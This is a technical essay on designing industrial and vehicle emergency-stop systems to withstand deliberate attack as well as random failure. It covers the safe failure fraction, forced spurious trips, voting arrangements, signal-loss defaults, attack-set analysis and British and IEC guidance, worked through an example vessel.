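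The analyst still has to specify the limits of what the intruder can do. Someone who could also enter the site might block the overflow pipe or wedge the float, and no design can withstand an attacker who can do everything. An owner with thirty hazardous vessels may also be unable to afford an overflow tank for each. The owner can rank the vessels by consequence without knowing an attack rate. But if two vessels would cause equal harm and only one has a remote maintenance connection, the owner also has to compare the attackers who could reach each one.

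## When an unneeded stop is the attack

An intruder can also harm the example vessel's owner by triggering an unneeded stop, for example by forging two high readings. The sixth premise is that such a stop is safe, and under one of the architectural constraints, a tendency to stop without cause even counts in a design's favour.

### Safe failure fraction

The safe failure fraction (SFF) helps decide how much redundancy a safety function needs:

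SFF = (λS + λDD) ÷ (λS + λDD + λDU)

Here λS is the rate of safe failures, λDD the rate of dangerous failures the diagnostics detect, and λDU the rate of dangerous failures they miss. Detected dangerous failures count as "safe" because the standards assume a crew repairs them at once.

Suppose one of the vessel's transmitters has two safe failures, two detected dangerous failures and one undetected dangerous failure per million hours. Its SFF is 80 per cent. For complex components, the IEC 61508 table reproduced in Lundteigen and Rausand's *Architectural Constraints* then allows SIL 1 for a single transmitter and SIL 2 for a group that can survive one failure. If a design change raises safe failures from two to seven, the SFF becomes 90 per cent and both limits go up by one SIL, even though the transmitter misses as many real overfills as before.

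Lundteigen and Rausand (2006), in *Assessment of Hardware Safety Integrity Requirements*, pointed out that a maker could even raise the safe failure fraction (SFF) by adding features unrelated to safety, since their failures were not dangerous. The 2010 edition no longer allowed this. According to O'Reilly, it emphasised that "safe" failures are only those that force a safe state, such as a needless stop. The numerator of the SFF is λS + λDD, which Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, gives as the rate of needless stops from one channel in a system that also stops on detected dangerous failures.

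Lundteigen and Rausand proposed replacing the SFF with a diagnostic failure fraction, which is the rate of dangerous detected failures (λDD) divided by the total failure rate. They wanted to discourage needless stops because these cause wear, create hazards while the crew restores the system and reduce confidence in alarms. In the example, the extra safe failures would lower the new fraction from 40 to 20 per cent.

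An engineer at the chip maker Analog Devices raises a different objection in *I Think I Might Be Losing My Faith in SFF*. The engineer compares a good component, with 50 dangerous failures per billion hours, and a cheap one, with 5,000, of which diagnostics detect 99 per cent. Both leave 50 undetected, yet only the cheap one meets the SFF requirement for SIL 3 without further diagnostics or redundancy. The engineer still thinks the SFF may be a good compromise. The draft of the next edition keeps it, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN IEC 61508-2:2025* (2025).

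The credit for safe failures is easy to defend when failures come from wear. A failure that closes the valve is obvious immediately, while one that would keep it open can stay hidden for a year. Needless stops are also rare. The original transmitter on its own would cause about one every 29 years, and the 2oo3 group about one every 570. Their timing is unrelated to what the plant is doing, so they seldom come at a bad moment.

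### Stops that someone orders

In late August 2023, someone stopped trains in Poland by transmitting a three-tone "radio-stop" command. Security Affairs' *Poland’s authorities investigate a hacking attack on country’s railways* reports that the radio system had neither encryption nor authentication. One security researcher estimated that the necessary equipment cost about 30 dollars. More than 20 trains stopped near Szczecin at about 23:30, and traffic resumed at around 02:00. The next day, false signals stopped trains between Warsaw and Białystok, according to CFTS's *Unauthorized interference in railway operations causing train stoppages increases in Poland*. Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023) reports that nearly 100 trains in total were stopped or delayed in at least four regions.

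Nobody would have predicted a weekend like that from failure rates for radios or brakes, because the equipment worked as designed and the number of stops depended on how often somebody transmitted.

Repeated stops matter because each one leads to a restart. Suppose the vessel stops needlessly once in ten years and one restart in 10,000 (an invented figure) causes an accident. These restarts then cause 10⁻⁵ accidents a year, which the owner can ignore. An intruder who forces a stop every week raises the rate to 5.2×10⁻³ a year, 26 times the owner's limit of one accident in 5,000 years.

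Frequent stops can also erode operators' trust in a safety function, and Ye warns that operators who lose that trust may bypass it, temporarily or permanently. An intruder who can force stops but cannot suppress them can therefore try to get the crew to bypass the function. If the crew bypasses the vessel's stop for a week while looking for a transmitter they believe is faulty, the chance of an accidental demand in that week is only about 1 in 500. But an intruder who also controls the BPCS can create a demand that week by opening the feed.

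Forged stop commands may even damage the braking system. American freight trains carry a device on the last wagon that applies the brakes when it receives a radio command from the locomotive. CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol* (2025) warns that the protocol relies on a checksum, so anyone with a software-defined radio can create a valid command. Such commands could stop the train suddenly, or overwhelm the brake system and make it fail. CISA knew of no such attacks.

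### The worst moment

Some unneeded stops are dangerous even if they happen only once. Lundteigen and Rausand give two examples in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*. In one, an airbag inflates while the car is moving. In the other, a valve closes on the outlet of a production separator, which separates oil, gas and water, and the vessel keeps filling.

A note to clause 7.4.2.3 of IEC 61508, which *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* quotes, says that the hazard analysis should consider whether activating a safety function, on a real demand or spuriously, will create a new hazard. If so, the plant may need another safety function to deal with it. The note is not binding, but an analyst who applies it together with the clause's requirement on malevolent action has to consider a stop timed by an attacker.

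The timing of an unneeded stop matters most for a road vehicle. *Impact of security on safety*, by Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher, describes a hazard study of an experimental self-driving vehicle. The team considered how each data flow between the vehicle's components could go wrong, including through malicious acts. They assumed expert attackers, since anyone can buy a car of the same model and practise on it. The vehicle made an emergency stop if its advanced cruise control failed, and the team listed too many such stops as a hazard. They also found that someone who could falsify the data sent to the planner that sets the target speed could apply the emergency brake at a chosen moment, such as in the middle of a junction.

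Suppose a car spends 1 per cent of its driving time in junctions and makes one needless emergency stop per 1,000 hours. If the stops happen at random, the car will stop in a junction once every 100,000 hours on average. An attacker who can trigger the stops can make every one happen in a junction, with a lorry approaching from the side.

The model in *Modelling Safety of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles (CAVs) under Cyber-Attacks on Perception* (Kosari, Popov and Roy, 2023) includes false alarms because a car that slows for no visible reason can surprise the drivers around it. With the parameters used, a false alarm lasts about four seconds, and about one in 86 million leads to an accident. Those values may be reasonable for ordinary traffic, but not for stops that an attacker times to happen at a junction. Kosari, Popov and Roy set the false alarm rate to zero in their experiments and left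 attacks that cause false alarms to future work.

Neither stopping nor driving on is always safe in a junction. Disabling the brake there would prevent the attack, but a child can run into the road in a junction too. A designer could instead make the car's response depend on the reason for stopping. An obstacle directly ahead would still trigger the brake at once, while a dead camera or a failed cruise control would make the car clear the junction slowly and then stop. An attacker would then have to fake an obstacle rather than just cause a fault. However, the car would have to keep driving safely for several seconds after a fault. Walsch (2014), in *Safety Architectures*, calls such systems fail-operational, as opposed to fail-safe systems, for which "off" is always safe.

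### How voting divides the attacker's work

Voting can make a stop harder to force, but at a price. An MooN group stops the equipment when at least M of its N channels call for it. To suppress the stop, an attacker must leave no more than M − 1 channels able to call, and so has to disable N − (M − 1) of them. To force a stop, the attacker needs M false calls. Adding the two gives

(N − M + 1) + M = N + 1

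If M of N channels must vote for a stop, an attacker must compromise M channels to force an unneeded stop and N − M + 1 to block a needed one. For a fixed N, the designer can therefore make one attack harder only by making the other easier. Adding a channel lets the designer make either attack require one more compromised channel without making the other easier. Keeping M the same makes a needed stop harder to block, while raising M by one makes an unneeded stop harder to force.

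The same trade-off exists for random failures. Ye shows that a group that is MooN for stopping is (N − M + 1)ooN for avoiding needless stops. The last two columns of the table use the failure rates from the SFF example, yearly tests, eight-hour repairs and a β of 5 per cent.

| Arrangement | Channels to disable to suppress a stop | Channels to forge to force one | PFD | Years between needless stops |
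|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | 1 | 1 | 4.4×10⁻³ | 29 |
| 1oo2 | 2 | 1 | 2.4×10⁻⁴ | 14 |
| 2oo2 | 1 | 2 | 8.8×10⁻³ | 570 |
| 2oo3 | 2 | 2 | 3.0×10⁻⁴ | 570 |

If an attacker has to work on each channel separately and succeeds one time in ten, they have a 1 per cent chance of suppressing the stop in a 1oo2 pair and a 19 per cent chance of forcing one. A 2oo2 pair reverses these figures. With 2oo3, both chances are 2.8 per cent. In an MooN system, forcing a stop takes M compromised channels and suppressing one takes N − M + 1. Both numbers must exceed f for the system to withstand f compromised channels in both directions. This requires at least 2f + 1 channels, the same number as in the majority guarantee for Byzantine failures.

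These counts lose their meaning when one method, such as using the shared maintenance password, works on every channel.

They also apply to one voted group at a time, while the stop channel consists of several components in series. Forcing a stop through the vessel's transmitters takes two forged readings, but cutting the single wire to the solenoid has the same effect. Adding a second shut-off valve helps protect against wear but gives an intruder a second solenoid wire to cut. An owner worried about forced stops needs to find the easiest point to attack in the whole channel, and on this vessel the solenoid wiring is an easier target than the transmitters.

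### When the signal goes silent

An attacker who cannot forge a message may still be able to jam it, so the designer has to decide in advance what the equipment will do without the signal.

| If the signal is lost | Jamming | Forging, without authentication |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | Suppresses a stop | A false "stop" forces one |
| Stop | Forces a stop | A false "all clear" suppresses one |

Authentication, which lets the receiver check who sent a message, defeats the attacks in the last column and would have prevented the false stops in Poland. It does not protect against jamming, because a receiver that picks up only noise has no message to check. Trains on the Polish system keep running when no tones arrive, so someone who jammed the frequency could still block a genuine radio-stop. Kosari and colleagues mention the same problem inside cars, where a unit that floods the internal network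 with high-priority messages prevents the others from transmitting.

Authentication can also block a real stop command. A receiver with the wrong key rejects genuine messages, so a system that keeps running when it receives no signal will miss the command.

In a voted group, the default decides how a silent channel is counted. Lundteigen and Rausand describe systems that switch from 2oo3 to 1oo2 when the diagnostics find a dangerous fault in one channel. In effect, the faulty channel counts as a vote to stop, because only one more vote is needed. If the system discards the channel but still requires two votes, the group becomes 2oo2 and the faulty channel in effect counts as a vote to carry on.

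A time limit on lost contact eases the choice between stopping and continuing, but does not remove it. European trains under radio control react when they have gone too long without a safe message from the control centre. ERA's *T_NVCONTACT*, an entry from the European Union's railway agency, defines that limit in seconds. A longer limit prevents brief interference from stopping the train, and a jammer has to transmit for longer to stop it. But a train at 160 km/h covers 1.3 km in 30 seconds, and may not receive an order to stop during that time.

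### Which default is right

For equipment with a stable safe state, the choice between stopping and carrying on by default depends on how much worse a missed stop is than a needless one. Suppose the vessel's controller loses two transmitter signals at random, an alarm sounds and the crew repairs the fault in eight hours. Stopping by default causes one needless stop each time this happens, while carrying on causes harm only if the level rises out of control during those eight hours. If the level does that once every ten years on average, the chance is about 1 in 11,000. Against random faults, stopping by default is therefore worthwhile only if an overfill is at least 11,000 times as bad as a needless stop, which is probably not true for a vessel of water.

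If an intruder jams the signals and then opens the feed, the carry-on default causes an overfill and the stop default causes a needless stop, so the stop default is better if an overfill is even slightly worse than a needless stop. Attacks therefore strengthen the case for stopping on silence where the attacker can also create the emergency, but weaken it where the attacker can only jam, because each burst of jamming then causes a stop that the carry-on default would have avoided.

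Equipment that is dangerous to stop, such as an aircraft in flight, should keep operating when it loses its signal. Jamming can then block a remote stop command, so the designer has to provide another way to stop the equipment that does not depend on the signal. Equipment can also react in stages instead of either stopping at once or carrying on. ERA's *Degraded situations (DEG)*, from the European manual for train drivers, shows that a train that cannot read a balise (a transponder between the rails) may make an emergency stop or only apply its ordinary service brake.

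### Is an unneeded stop still the lesser harm?

Defenders of the sixth premise can accept all this and still say that a needless stop is usually better than a missed one. Both the Polish case and the TRITON attack support them. The University of Pittsburgh's *Securing Trains from Cyber Threats* reports that the Polish railway said the false signals could not have harmed anyone. In the TRITON case, a needless stop exposed the attack.

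SANS, a security training organisation, argues that an intruder who only wants a shutdown can cause one more easily through the ordinary control system, which is more accessible and offers more options. On the vessel, an intruder in the BPCS can close the feed's control valve. The owner should not give up much protection against overfilling to make the safety system harder to trip, because that would not hinder this intruder.

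This argument is convincing for the vessel and for most process plants, but not for Poland's railways, where a person with a cheap radio could trigger the emergency stop without any access to the control system. It also fails for the car in the junction, because stopping there unnecessarily can be as deadly as failing to stop when needed.

Even for the vessel, the reply compares one needless stop with one missed stop. It does not cover a series of needless stops that leads the crew to bypass the trip and so causes a missed stop. The owner can keep 2oo3 voting and the default to stop, but has to investigate repeated unexplained trips as a possible attack before anyone bypasses a transmitter.

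## What a stop mechanism must satisfy against an adversary

A PFD of 3.0×10⁻⁴ measures how often the example vessel's three voted transmitters will fail through wear, but it does not help the owner decide whether the shared maintenance password is a bigger weakness than the data link. That decision requires an adversarial failure model, which consists of a description of the attacker, the outcomes that the stop must prevent, and the smallest sets of things that the attacker must control to cause each outcome.

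### The adversarial failure model

The description of the attacker covers access, capabilities, knowledge and time. Access means the parts of the system the attacker can reach, whether over a network, in person or through a supplier. Time means how long the attacker can prepare and how long they can stay in the system unnoticed. In a later paper on smart devices (instruments and components with a microprocessor), Bloomfield and colleagues grade attackers on five levels.

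| Level | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| A | Has no access to the system, but may run scripts that others wrote |
| B | Can touch the equipment, for example to plug in a maintenance console, but has no training or authorisation to do so |
| C | Has basic security skills, public information and standard industrial tools, and can influence insiders with routine skills |
| D | Is an expert who customises tools, practises on the same equipment, has proprietary information and can influence knowledgeable insiders |
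| E | Also develops new tools and large test beds, coordinates the timing of several attacks and can influence expert insiders |

Unlike the IEC 62443 security levels, this scale mentions insiders and physical access, so it is easier to apply to a particular plant. But it lists coordinated timing only at level E. On the vessel, someone at a workstation that programs both control systems could disable the stop and open the feed in one evening, so the owner should not assume that a coordinated attack requires an expert.

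It is safer to assume the attacker knows the plant. A hazard study lists the combinations of failures that lead to an accident. Edward Marszal, president of the safety consultancy Kenexis, warns in a company podcast that such a study is effectively an instruction manual for blowing up the plant if the wrong people get it.

The outcomes should be physical events, because an intruder in the controller does no harm until the liquid is affected. For the vessel, the owner might list an overfill timed by the attacker, an accidental overfill that the stop fails to prevent, and an unnecessary stop.

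An attack set for an outcome is a group of items that lets an attacker cause the outcome once they control all of them. It counts as one of the smallest sets if the attack fails when any item is missing. Reliability engineers already look for "minimal cut sets", the smallest combinations of failures that defeat a function, and an analyst can often find both kinds of set from the same fault tree. For random failures, the analyst multiplies the probabilities within each cut set and adds the products:

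P(stop fails) ≈ Σ (p₁ × p₂ × …), summed over all cut sets

For an attack, the analyst lists everything that the attacker can control in the time available. If R is that list, then

the stop holds against R if no attack set lies entirely within R

The resulting claim is that the stop "holds unless the attacker controls these items", instead of "fails with probability p". A more durable transmitter lowers p but does not change the attack sets. The new claim is also easier to refute, because a tester can disprove it by causing one overfill with fewer items than it lists, whereas a single failure is little evidence about a PFD. However, the claim gives no frequency, and it is only as complete as the analyst's knowledge of the plant. For example, a model made before anyone found the message bug would not have included it.

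### The vessel as built

Suppose one workstation programs both the BPCS and the safety controller, nobody has fixed the message bug, and the three transmitters share a maintenance password. The table leaves out the operators, who might still close the feed by hand if their alarm works.

| Outcome | Smallest attack sets |
|---|---|
| Overfill at a moment the attacker picks | The workstation; or the BPCS; or the control valve and shut-off valve, both by hand |
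| Accidental overfill that the stop fails to prevent | The workstation; or the data link; or the transmitters' password and a handheld device; or the shut-off valve by hand |
| Needless stop | The wire to the solenoid; or the BPCS; or the workstation; or two transmitter cables |

An intruder can cause an overfill from the BPCS alone, by opening the feed and sending the long message that freezes the safety controller. The 2oo3 voting lengthens only one attack in the table, the one that cuts transmitter cables.

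The number of items in a set does not measure the effort an attacker needs. The password is a single item, but using it requires a visit to the site, while an intruder may reach the BPCS from another country. The analyst therefore has to compare the sets with what each kind of attacker can reach.

### How practitioners look for attack sets

Process plants can start from their process hazard analysis, in which engineers go through the plant section by section, ask what could cause a deviation such as high pressure or low flow, and list the safeguards. *Security process hazard analysis review* (Marszal, 2016) describes how to reuse that list. For each accident, the analyst asks whether an attacker who had taken over the control system could trigger its cause and defeat every safeguard. Control loops, safety instrumented functions and operators' responses to alarms count as "hackable", while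 a spring-loaded relief valve does not. If the cause and all the safeguards are hackable, the plant either adds a safeguard that is not hackable or sets an IEC 62443 security level according to the severity of the accident.

The review asks the right central question, and it costs little because the plant has already paid for the hazard analysis. But the analyst drops any scenario whose cause cannot be hacked, even though an intruder could disable the stop and leave it disabled until the cause occurs by accident. For the vessel, if an altered program stays in place for ten years, there is a 63 per cent chance of an accidental demand in that time. The analyst also drops any scenario with a safeguard that cannot be hacked, however unreliable that safeguard is. A relief valve with an isolation valve beside it may fail one time in ten, and during an attack it could be the only safeguard left.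 An owner who uses the review should therefore also list the accidents in which only the safeguards can be hacked, and check how reliable the last remaining safeguard is.

Idaho National Laboratory's *Consequence-Driven Cyber-Informed Engineering* (CCE) considers a more powerful attacker and assumes that a network targeted by a skilled and determined adversary "can and will be penetrated". In *CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020), the CCE team assumes that the attacker has physical and network access, every credential, the necessary equipment and a good understanding of the process. The team scores possible events by their consequences, using criteria such as safety, duration and cost, and does not consider how likely an attack is. It then maps the systems behind the worst events and works out what an attacker would need to cause them.

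In the last phase, the team looks first for "protections", which make the event impossible by cyber means, and then for "mitigations", which help detect, contain or recover from an attack. In the laboratory's simplest example of a protection, a programmable controller runs the pump that fills a storage tank, and a separate float switch in the tank physically disconnects the pump from its power supply.

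That float switch does not stop the attacker the method assumes, because someone with physical access could tie it down. Freeman and colleagues say only that, with the switch installed, nobody could cause the overfill by cyber means alone. The claim is sound, but it applies to a weaker attacker. This is a good reason to write a separate R for each kind of attacker instead of one list for an attacker who can do everything.

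Dale Peterson, who writes about the security of industrial control systems, makes a different complaint in *Consequence and INL's CCE* (2021). He was disappointed that the method is not primarily about reducing consequences, although its promoters had argued for years that a highly skilled attacker will get in whatever the owner does. The objection has some merit, because if attackers always get in, an owner should be wary of relying on a mitigation that has to catch them in time. But the laboratory does put protections first, and it accepts that some plants cannot have a protection.

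de Salis (2021), in *CYBER and IEC61511*, reports that government regulators increasingly regard the usual hazard study as the wrong tool for cyber risk. The alternative in that paper is still close to Marszal's review. The analyst lists the major accidents, lists the barriers against each, and asks which barriers can be made independent of any cyber attack. De Salis adds that the barriers must differ from one another, since otherwise the technique that defeats one will defeat the next. De Salis, who helps to write both IEC 61511 and IEC 62443, also thinks that any SIL assessment for cyber attack has to be qualitative for now because there are too few data for a quantitative one.

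### What the stop has to satisfy

The owner can derive requirements from the vessel's short attack sets by asking what would eliminate each set or add an item to it that is hard for the attacker to reach. These requirements replace the six premises behind the PFD. A description of the attacker replaces the first premise, a stable failure rate, and it needs a review date because attackers improve.

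A stop mechanism needs a last layer that no message can alter. Suppose the owner fits a float switch near the top of the vessel and wires it into the solenoid's circuit, in series with the controller's output. When the liquid lifts the float, the circuit opens and the valve closes, whatever program the controller is running. This replaces the third and fourth premises, that the stop fails independently of demands and that the layers fail independently of each other. An intruder on the network can still choose when the demand occurs and disable every programmable layer, but the float will still respond.

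Marszal lists other safeguards of this kind, including relief devices, check valves, mechanical overspeed trips and relays that monitor the current from an instrument. Not all of them work for every hazard. In one of his examples, hydrogen cools a reactor between beds of catalyst. If the hydrogen fails, the reaction heats itself until the piping melts. Neither a relief valve nor a stronger vessel would prevent this, because the temperature has no upper limit. The remedy is to duplicate the temperature trip in analogue hardware, with a second thermocouple, an analogue transmitter and a current relay that cuts power to the shut-off valve's solenoid. If a release could kill several people off site, the alternative to this analogue trip would be security level 4, which Marszal considers very difficult for most plants to achieve.

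The analogue copy protects against an altered program but not against a seized valve, because it uses the same shut-off valve as the digital trip. Its thermocouple also sits in the same protective tube, so an analyst should not credit the copy as a separate layer against wear.

A non-programmable layer costs money to install and test, and it is another source of needless stops. Someone has to go to the equipment with tools to change its setting. It also can't protect against hazards that no simple device can detect, such as a mixture that becomes dangerous only at certain combinations of temperature, pressure and composition. Buyers have to check its parts for microprocessors, which Bloomfield and colleagues say some devices, including relays, may now contain. Nuclear plants have long used a second, different system to back up the reactor shutdown system. The International Atomic Energy Agency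 finds no consensus on how much diversity is enough, and countries differ on whether the backup should be analogue or programmable.

Marszal goes further in *Security PHA review for analyzing process plant vulnerability to cyberattack*, arguing that well-designed plants do not need cybersecurity to prevent a catastrophic loss of containment. This is plausible for overfills and overpressure, but less convincing for hazards that need a calculation to detect. The argument also does not cover needless stops or people with physical access.

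The second premise, independent channels, needs to be replaced by a stricter requirement than separate cables, which is that the channels share nothing an attacker can use. For each pair of channels, and for the BPCS and the safety system, the owner lists the workstations, credentials, suppliers and update paths of each. An attacker may be able to defeat both through any one item that appears on both lists. Freeman and colleagues give the example of a fleet of ships in which one supplier makes a component for every ship, so an attacker may need to interfere with the supply chain in only one place. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest buying devices anonymously or at random, so that a supplier does not know where each will go, and evaluating the devices actually delivered instead of a typical sample.

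Separation requires two sets of tools, spares and training. It does not stop a technician who has access to both systems, or an attacker who prepares two methods. Products from different brands may also contain the same software.

**A physical switch against program changes.** A key switch on the safety controller can block new programs, even from an intruder with stolen passwords. This supports the third premise, because someone on the network can no longer choose when the stop will fail. The switch must block changes in hardware, because altered firmware could ignore a switch position that it only reads. Technicians must then visit the cabinet for each legitimate change, which slows urgent repairs. If they unlock the controller for four hours a year, it is open 0.05 per cent of the time, but a patient intruder can wait for those hours. The switch also doesn't stop messages that exploit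 a fault in the approved program, such as the vessel's long message.

**Tests of identity.** Intruders have rewritten protective logic, as in the 2026 campaign against American controllers. The fifth premise, that test results are true, therefore needs an identity test, which compares the installed program with an approved copy, as well as a response test. An attacker must then also control the approved copy and the computer that makes the comparison. The identity test takes technicians' time and needs a secure place for the copy. It does not detect a malicious change by the maker, and a valid digital signature would not reveal one either, because it shows only who released the program.

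Commands must be authenticated and fresh. A 16-bit checksum misses only about one in 65,536 randomly corrupted messages, but an attacker can calculate the correct checksum for a forged message. Without the secret key, an attacker has about one chance in 3×10³⁸ of guessing the right 128-bit authentication code. Without a freshness check, however, an intruder could record a genuine restart command and replay it after a later stop. A counter or a one-time random number in each message prevents this.

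This requirement replaces part of the sixth premise, that an unneeded stop is safe, and it also covers unneeded restarts. Its drawback is key management, since a receiver with the wrong key rejects a real stop. Where stopping is safe, a designer can accept stops from a plain hard-wired button and require authentication only for restarts. Bloomfield and colleagues note that an emergency may call for a manual override of the security policy, and the analyst then has to add the override to the attack sets. Authentication also doesn't protect against false measurements, because a transmitter that someone has rescaled sends its wrong reading with a valid code.

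A written decision about what the equipment does when it loses a signal replaces the rest of the sixth premise. The vessel, for example, closes its feed. Anyone who cuts the cables can therefore cause a needless stop, and equipment with no safe state has no good response to a lost signal.

**Recovery after compromise.** When a transmitter wears out, a technician replaces it and the channel is as good as before. After an intrusion, the owner may not know what else has changed. Freeman and colleagues score events partly by this loss of confidence, and describe cases where an organisation cannot run the same system again because the risk of another attack is too high. The vessel needs a spare controller that has never been on the network, a clean copy of the program, and a written rule for who may restart the feed and after which checks. Bloomfield and colleagues cite the principle that a system's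 security should not depend on anything that is hard to change, which is difficult to follow for safety equipment designed to last decades. Recovery ties up money in spares and keeps the plant shut for longer, and the intruder may return by the same route.

### The vessel after the redesign

Suppose the owner fixes the message bug, makes the data link physically one-way, and gives the safety controller its own locked workstation and key switch. The owner also gives each transmitter its own password, adds a second shut-off valve to the feed line, and wires the float switch so it can cut the power to both solenoids. Only an operator beside the vessel can restart the feed, by reading the sight glass and then pressing a button, so the owner does not need to manage keys for remote commands.

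| Outcome | Smallest attack sets after the redesign |
|---|---|
| Overfill at a moment the attacker picks | The BPCS, the safety workstation, the key switch and the float switch; or the BPCS, two transmitters and the float switch; or the BPCS and both shut-off valves by hand |
| Accidental overfill that the stop fails to prevent | The same sets without the BPCS |
| Needless stop | The float switch; or the wire to either solenoid; or the BPCS |

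(In the first row, an attacker could also open the control valve by hand instead of using the BPCS.)

Every set in the first two rows now contains something a person has to touch. The stop therefore holds against an intruder who controls the BPCS and the safety workstation but cannot enter the site, even if a technician has left the key switch unlocked.

It does not hold against a technician working alone on the night shift, who can wedge both shut-off valves and open the feed. The longer attack sets do little to stop someone who can reach every item in them. The owner could lock the float switch and valves in a cage, require two people for work on them, or build an overflow into a larger tank. De Salis also recommends tagging the safeguards that must resist cyber attack so that nobody alters them by mistake, although a tag may show an insider which safeguards to target.

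Someone on site can now force a stop more easily, because the float switch and the second solenoid wire are new places to do it. This tradeoff is acceptable for the vessel because its safe state is a closed feed.

### Why the owner still has to calculate the PFD

The redesign adds parts that wear out. Suppose the float switch has 2×10⁻⁶ hidden dangerous failures per hour, which gives a PFD of 8.8×10⁻³ with a yearly test. Suppose the owner is also considering an electronic unit, with 10⁻⁶ such failures per hour, that authenticates each signal before it reaches the solenoids. Both rates are invented. The table uses the earlier figures for the transmitters and valves and leaves out the controller.

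| Design | PFD | Band |
|---|---|---|
| Three transmitters, one valve | 9.5×10⁻³ | SIL 2 |
| Three transmitters, two valves | 8.7×10⁻⁴ | SIL 3 |
| The same with the float switch | 5.8×10⁻⁴ | SIL 3 |
| The same with a unit that checks only the controller's signals | 6.3×10⁻⁴ | SIL 3 |
| The same with a unit that checks the controller's and the float switch's signals | 5.0×10⁻³ | SIL 2 |

In the last design, the unit that the owner bought for security makes the stop almost nine times as likely to fail by chance, because a failed unit blocks every stop. In the design above it, the float switch has its own route to the valves, so the unit does little harm. An analyst who looked only at attack sets would miss this difference.

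The calculation also gives the last layer's failure rate during an attack. If an intruder has disabled the transmitters and the controller, the float switch and valves still fail by chance about once in 107 demands. Assuming the earlier invented figure of 5×10⁻⁴ successful attacks a year, all over the network, attacks would cause 4.7×10⁻⁶ overfills a year and random failures would cause 5.8×10⁻⁵. The total is about one overfill in 16,000 years, compared with one in 690 years for the original vessel and a limit of one in 5,000 years. If one successful attacker in ten could also reach the float switch, overfills would rise to about one in 9,000 years.

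These results depend on the yearly test. A float switch that nobody had tested for ten years would have an average PFD of about 8 per cent. The switch will also trip by mistake. If it does so at a rate of 2×10⁻⁶ per hour, the average time between needless stops from the level sensors falls from 570 years to about 52.

### British guidance and joint safety and security arguments

The HSE published its operational guidance on the subject (OG86, or OG-0086) in March 2017. According to HSE's *Cyber security*, the guidance is mainly for inspectors, but operators of major-hazard sites can also use it to see how they might comply with the law. De Salis values its attention to defence in depth and different types of barrier, but objects that a later edition lists "no special requirements" for diversity. This makes the guidance less useful to the vessel's owner, who, without such requirements, might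 mistake several passwords and firewalls for several independent barriers.

ISA/IEC 62443 is replacing the OG86 guidance as the benchmark. Two HSE inspectors presented the change at a conference in October 2025 (Evans and Buttrick, *Moving from OG86 to ISA/IEC 62443*, 2025). Capula's *Transitioning from OG86 to ISA/IEC 62443* (2026) gives 1 April 2026 as the starting date for the major-hazard sites that need stronger security, and exida's *OG-0086 is being phased out* (2026) still described a transition in September. Capula, a consultancy that advises on the change, says that sites must now trace each hazard through the possible attack paths and required security level to the controls and the evidence for them. This is closer to an adversarial failure model than a general list of good practice is. However, the vessel's owner could not learn from a security level alone that the BPCS and the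 safety controller share a workstation.

An owner also has to combine the reliability and security claims. For the vessel, the reliability claim would be that the PFD is 5.8×10⁻⁴ with yearly tests, and the security claim would be that the stop holds against anyone who cannot touch the equipment. The owner cannot add a probability to a condition, but an argument can show where each claim depends on the other. The security claim assumes that the float switch works, which the reliability calculation supports. The PFD assumes that the program is the approved one, which the identity test supports. A security update can affect both claims.

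*Security Informed Safety* (SISWG, 2025), from a working group of Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club, gives guidance on building such an argument because little existed before. It uses the Safety-Security Assurance Framework, in which safety and security specialists keep their own analyses but exchange information at agreed points. This suits teams with different methods and working speeds, but someone must notice when a change on one side matters to the other. The club says its companion guidance on evaluating risk is still in development, so the harder question of how to weigh the two claims remains open. The UK government's *Cyber Security Advisory* (2025) warns that unmanaged conflicts between security, safety and the people who use a system can create new safety and security failures.

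### Evidence that the methods work

The best evidence for a non-programmable last layer is physical, since a message cannot change a float's buoyancy and an engineer can check the wiring by eye. The evidence for the wider methods is much weaker.

HSE's *Cyber Security Trial Inspections Summary Report* describes visits to a small group of volunteer operators between November 2017 and May 2018. None had met all the objectives of OG86, which was then about a year old. They had made more progress on managing risk and protecting their systems than on detecting attacks and limiting the damage. HSE expected the rest of the industry to be further behind, since the volunteers were already working on the problem. The inspections measured compliance, so they cannot show whether a compliant plant is harder to attack, but they suggest that an owner should not count on detection and recovery without testing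 them.

The product description in R&D World's *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering* calls pilot studies of the Idaho method with a large electric utility and a national security platform "transformationally effective" but gives no measurements. Freeman, one of the method's developers, told Industrial Cyber that the approach has some weaknesses but argued that an engineering-first mindset still provides some resilience as attackers improve. Peterson (2019) gave the book on Marszal's review four stars out of five and praised it as a short and effective description of the process. That opinion is about the book and does not compare plants that used the method with plants that did not.

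Such a comparison would be difficult because destructive attacks on process plants are rare and owners seldom publicise them. An owner can still test the claim at a particular plant. Before the example vessel goes into service, the crew could fill it with water, give the testers full control of the BPCS and the safety workstation, and see whether the float switch closes the feed.
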